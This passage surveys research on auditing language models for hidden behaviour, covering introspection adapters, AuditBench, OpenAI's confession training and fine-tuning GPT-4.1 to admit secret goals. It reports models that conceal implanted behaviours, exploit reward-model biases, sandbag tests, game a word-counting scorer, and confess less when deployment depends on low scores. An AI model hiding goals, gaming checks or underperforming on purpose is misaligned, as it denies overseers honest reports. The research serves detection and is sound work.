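Such inventions are a known problem with a related method, which asks for a description of the model's habits instead of a review of one answer. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with about 600 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each fine-tuned to have a chosen behaviour. One version kept bringing up tidal pools, and another introduced errors when a user asked it to fix spelling. The researchers then trained one adapter across all these versions to describe the behaviour in response to general questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics. They trained the adapter further to favour accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones.

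These labels are more reliable than Claude's reviews because the researchers implanted the behaviours themselves. Creating so many models takes a lot of resources, but afterwards an auditor can apply the same adapter to any new model fine-tuned from the same original.

The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning behaviours that they had learned not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the agent used the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best tool that used the models' internals. The adapter's own descriptions were correct at least occasionally for 50 of the 56 models.

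The model that exploited reward-model biases reported 16 of its 52 trained habits with the adapter and only 2 without it. But it never reported the goal behind all of the habits, which was to get high scores from reward models. This was a harder test than the persona had faced, because the adapter had not been trained on that model.

The adapter's main weakness is false alarms. It tends to attribute some of the behaviours from its training to models that have none of them. The researchers also tried it on two models that hide their abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. It reported something like this in 33% of replies, compared with 16% for similar models that don't do it, so one such reply only about doubles the odds that a model is hiding its abilities.

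Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, independently tested introspection adapters on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. They asked each model 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one reply described the right behaviour. The adapter succeeded on every question for a model that inserts French phrases into English replies, but on none for a model that switches entirely to French. For this last model and one other, at least 99% of the replies confidently described a behaviour the model didn't have. The success rate for the French-phrases behaviour also fell from 100% to 10% when the researchers used different fine-tuning settings to train it.

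A split-personality reviewer trained on the public Qwen data was also tried on the model that switches to French. It appeared to succeed on 44 of the 100 questions, but none of those 44 replies mentioned French. The reviews used vague phrases like "hidden behavioral patterns", which could describe almost any model. The comparison is preliminary and somewhat unfair to the reviewer, which had been trained to review answers and had no suspicious ones to review here. Still, it shows that a model grading the replies can easily mistake a vague confession for a correct one.

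Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method trains a new adapter for each model, using that model's fine-tuning data. They measure the average difference in the model's activations between this data and ordinary prompts, then train the adapter to maintain that difference while the model answers general questions about itself. The average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter, and the share of replies that described a false behaviour fell from 59% to 29%.

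They repeated the procedure at five points during the training of the French-switching model. The success rate was at most 8% while the model had learned little of the behaviour, and above 50% once it reliably switched to French. The fine-tuning data was the same throughout, so the reports depended on what the model had learned and didn't just summarise the data. However, the reports often gave the wrong trigger for the behaviour, such as a greeting in Spanish.

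### Rewarding a confession only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that needs no separate adapter. The model first answers the user, and a system message then asks it for a *confession*. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts. During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn another for admitting to cheating.

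Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a post on the company's alignment blog, why they don't expect the model to learn to deceive the second scorer too. Suppose a task is so hard that an honest attempt succeeds 10% of the time, while a trick fools the first scorer 50% of the time. The trick then gets more reward on average. But if the model can convince the second scorer more than 50% of the time by showing how it cheated, an honest confession gets more reward on average than a lie that works half the time.

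In one experiment that supports this, the model had to write sentences of a fixed length, and the scorer was bad at counting words. The model learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, whatever the sentence's actual length. The scorer accepted these answers more and more often, but the model's confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures.

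OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. It reports an average false negative rate of 4.4%, which it describes as the probability that the model breaks its instructions and then doesn't confess. Taken literally, this is a share of all answers, whereas the miss rate is the share of violations that the model doesn't confess. The miss rate would be 8.8% if the model broke its instructions in half of its answers, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

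OpenAI found that almost all the misses came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate lying, but it makes it harder to tell what the training achieved, because a model that rarely lies in its confessions can still improve by being more thorough. To show that the training makes a model more honest, researchers would need to start with one that lies in its confessions.

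Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, it was more likely after the training to say clearly that it had broken an instruction. The exception was a test in which the model would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, where confessions seemed to get worse. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted that it had given wrong answers but left out its motive, staying below the limit, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

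Barak and colleagues point out that a confession covers only what the request asks for, so it may miss problems nobody thought to ask about. They hope the model confesses better because it can use the activations from its own answer. As of January 2026, they had not tested this by comparing its confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's.

### Practising on small mistakes

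In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried a much smaller intervention, fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half, the model gave a right answer and confirmed it when asked. In the other half, it gave a wrong answer and admitted it. The training covered both parts of the conversation, so the model learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

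They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden goal in its system prompt and an instruction to keep it secret. In one, it had to book only American Airlines flights, although other airlines were much cheaper. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden goal, and scored its replies with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of admissions that are true and recall is the share of hidden goals that the model admits. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted one, so it scored 0. The trained model scored 0.98 and almost never confessed to a goal it didn't have. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and none from the original model.

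A model trained to admit mistakes about school facts also becomes more likely to admit a secret goal. But the goal was written in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat text it could still read. The result shows that training can make a model more willing to disclose what it has been told. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a goal acquired in training might be different.

The training also made the model less likely to follow its system prompt when the prompt conflicted with a user's request. It followed the system prompt in 61% of these cases, down from 72%. The instruction to keep the goal secret was in the system prompt, so some of the confessions may reflect weaker obedience rather than greater honesty. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause.

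To avoid such side effects, the researchers also had the original model do the task and the trained copy answer questions about it afterwards. This copy has the same role as the persona in an adapter. It detected hidden goals almost as well but recovered fewer details, and it was more easily misled when the prompt supplied an innocent goal as a cover story.

### What the model represents and what the labels contain

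These methods can reveal only what the model represents in a form it can put into words. This may explain why the persona misses invented statistics and why confessions fail when the model is confused. It may also limit what anyone can learn from Llama-3.3-70B, the source of much of this evidence. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that both the ordinary Llama and the version that exploits reward-model biases answered questions about their own goals and training unreliably. It also warns that the altered version may be unable to identify its secret objective by introspection. The persona's reviews show that this version can at least name individual biases. But a model can act on something it can't yet report, as Atkinson and colleagues found with learned preferences.

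A separate problem is that the training rewards a report for matching a label. If the person or model that writes the labels is wrong about what happened inside the main model, the reviewer can learn that mistake. The choice of training examples also affects reports. When Shenoy and colleagues added models with harmless behaviours to an adapter's training, the adapter described the bad behaviours of some AuditBench models in 26% of replies instead of 41%. The audited models were the same, but the adapter had apparently learned to expect harmless behaviour.

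Li and colleagues tested training labels that contradict the model's own view. They chose very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 kept giving the same wrong answer, and trained one copy to describe that answer as false and the right answer as true. These labels matched the facts but not what the model seemed to believe, and the training made the copy hardly any more willing to reveal hidden goals. Training another copy to describe its usual wrong answer as true restored most of the gain in willingness. So a factually correct label can be the wrong one for teaching honesty. Claude's reviews carry the same risk whenever Claude and the main model would disagree about whether an answer was misleading.

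Labels don't have to be perfect. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. The labels described the model's behaviour before this training, which changed that behaviour somewhat. The researchers limited the change to a small one by also training the model to keep answering ordinary questions as before.

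In test cases where the model's new behaviour differed from what the old labels would have predicted, its explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for judgements about personal disputes and 63% for refusals. The model had therefore learned to describe its current behaviour, although no label contained that information. In the test with hints, edits to the model's activations that changed its answer tended to change its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89.

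The effect disappeared when the model's behaviour could drift freely, and its explanations then matched the old behaviour better. Blandfort and Pawar also had less success when they fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to make narrow predictions about themselves that didn't carry over well to other behaviours, and the training changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict.

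Guo and colleagues could measure how inaccurate their labels were because they could run the model with and without the hint. Claude's paired prompts allow nearly the same comparison for a single instruction, such as the one not to upset the user. For a goal the model picked up in training, there is usually no version of the model without that goal, so researchers can't check whether the label is right.
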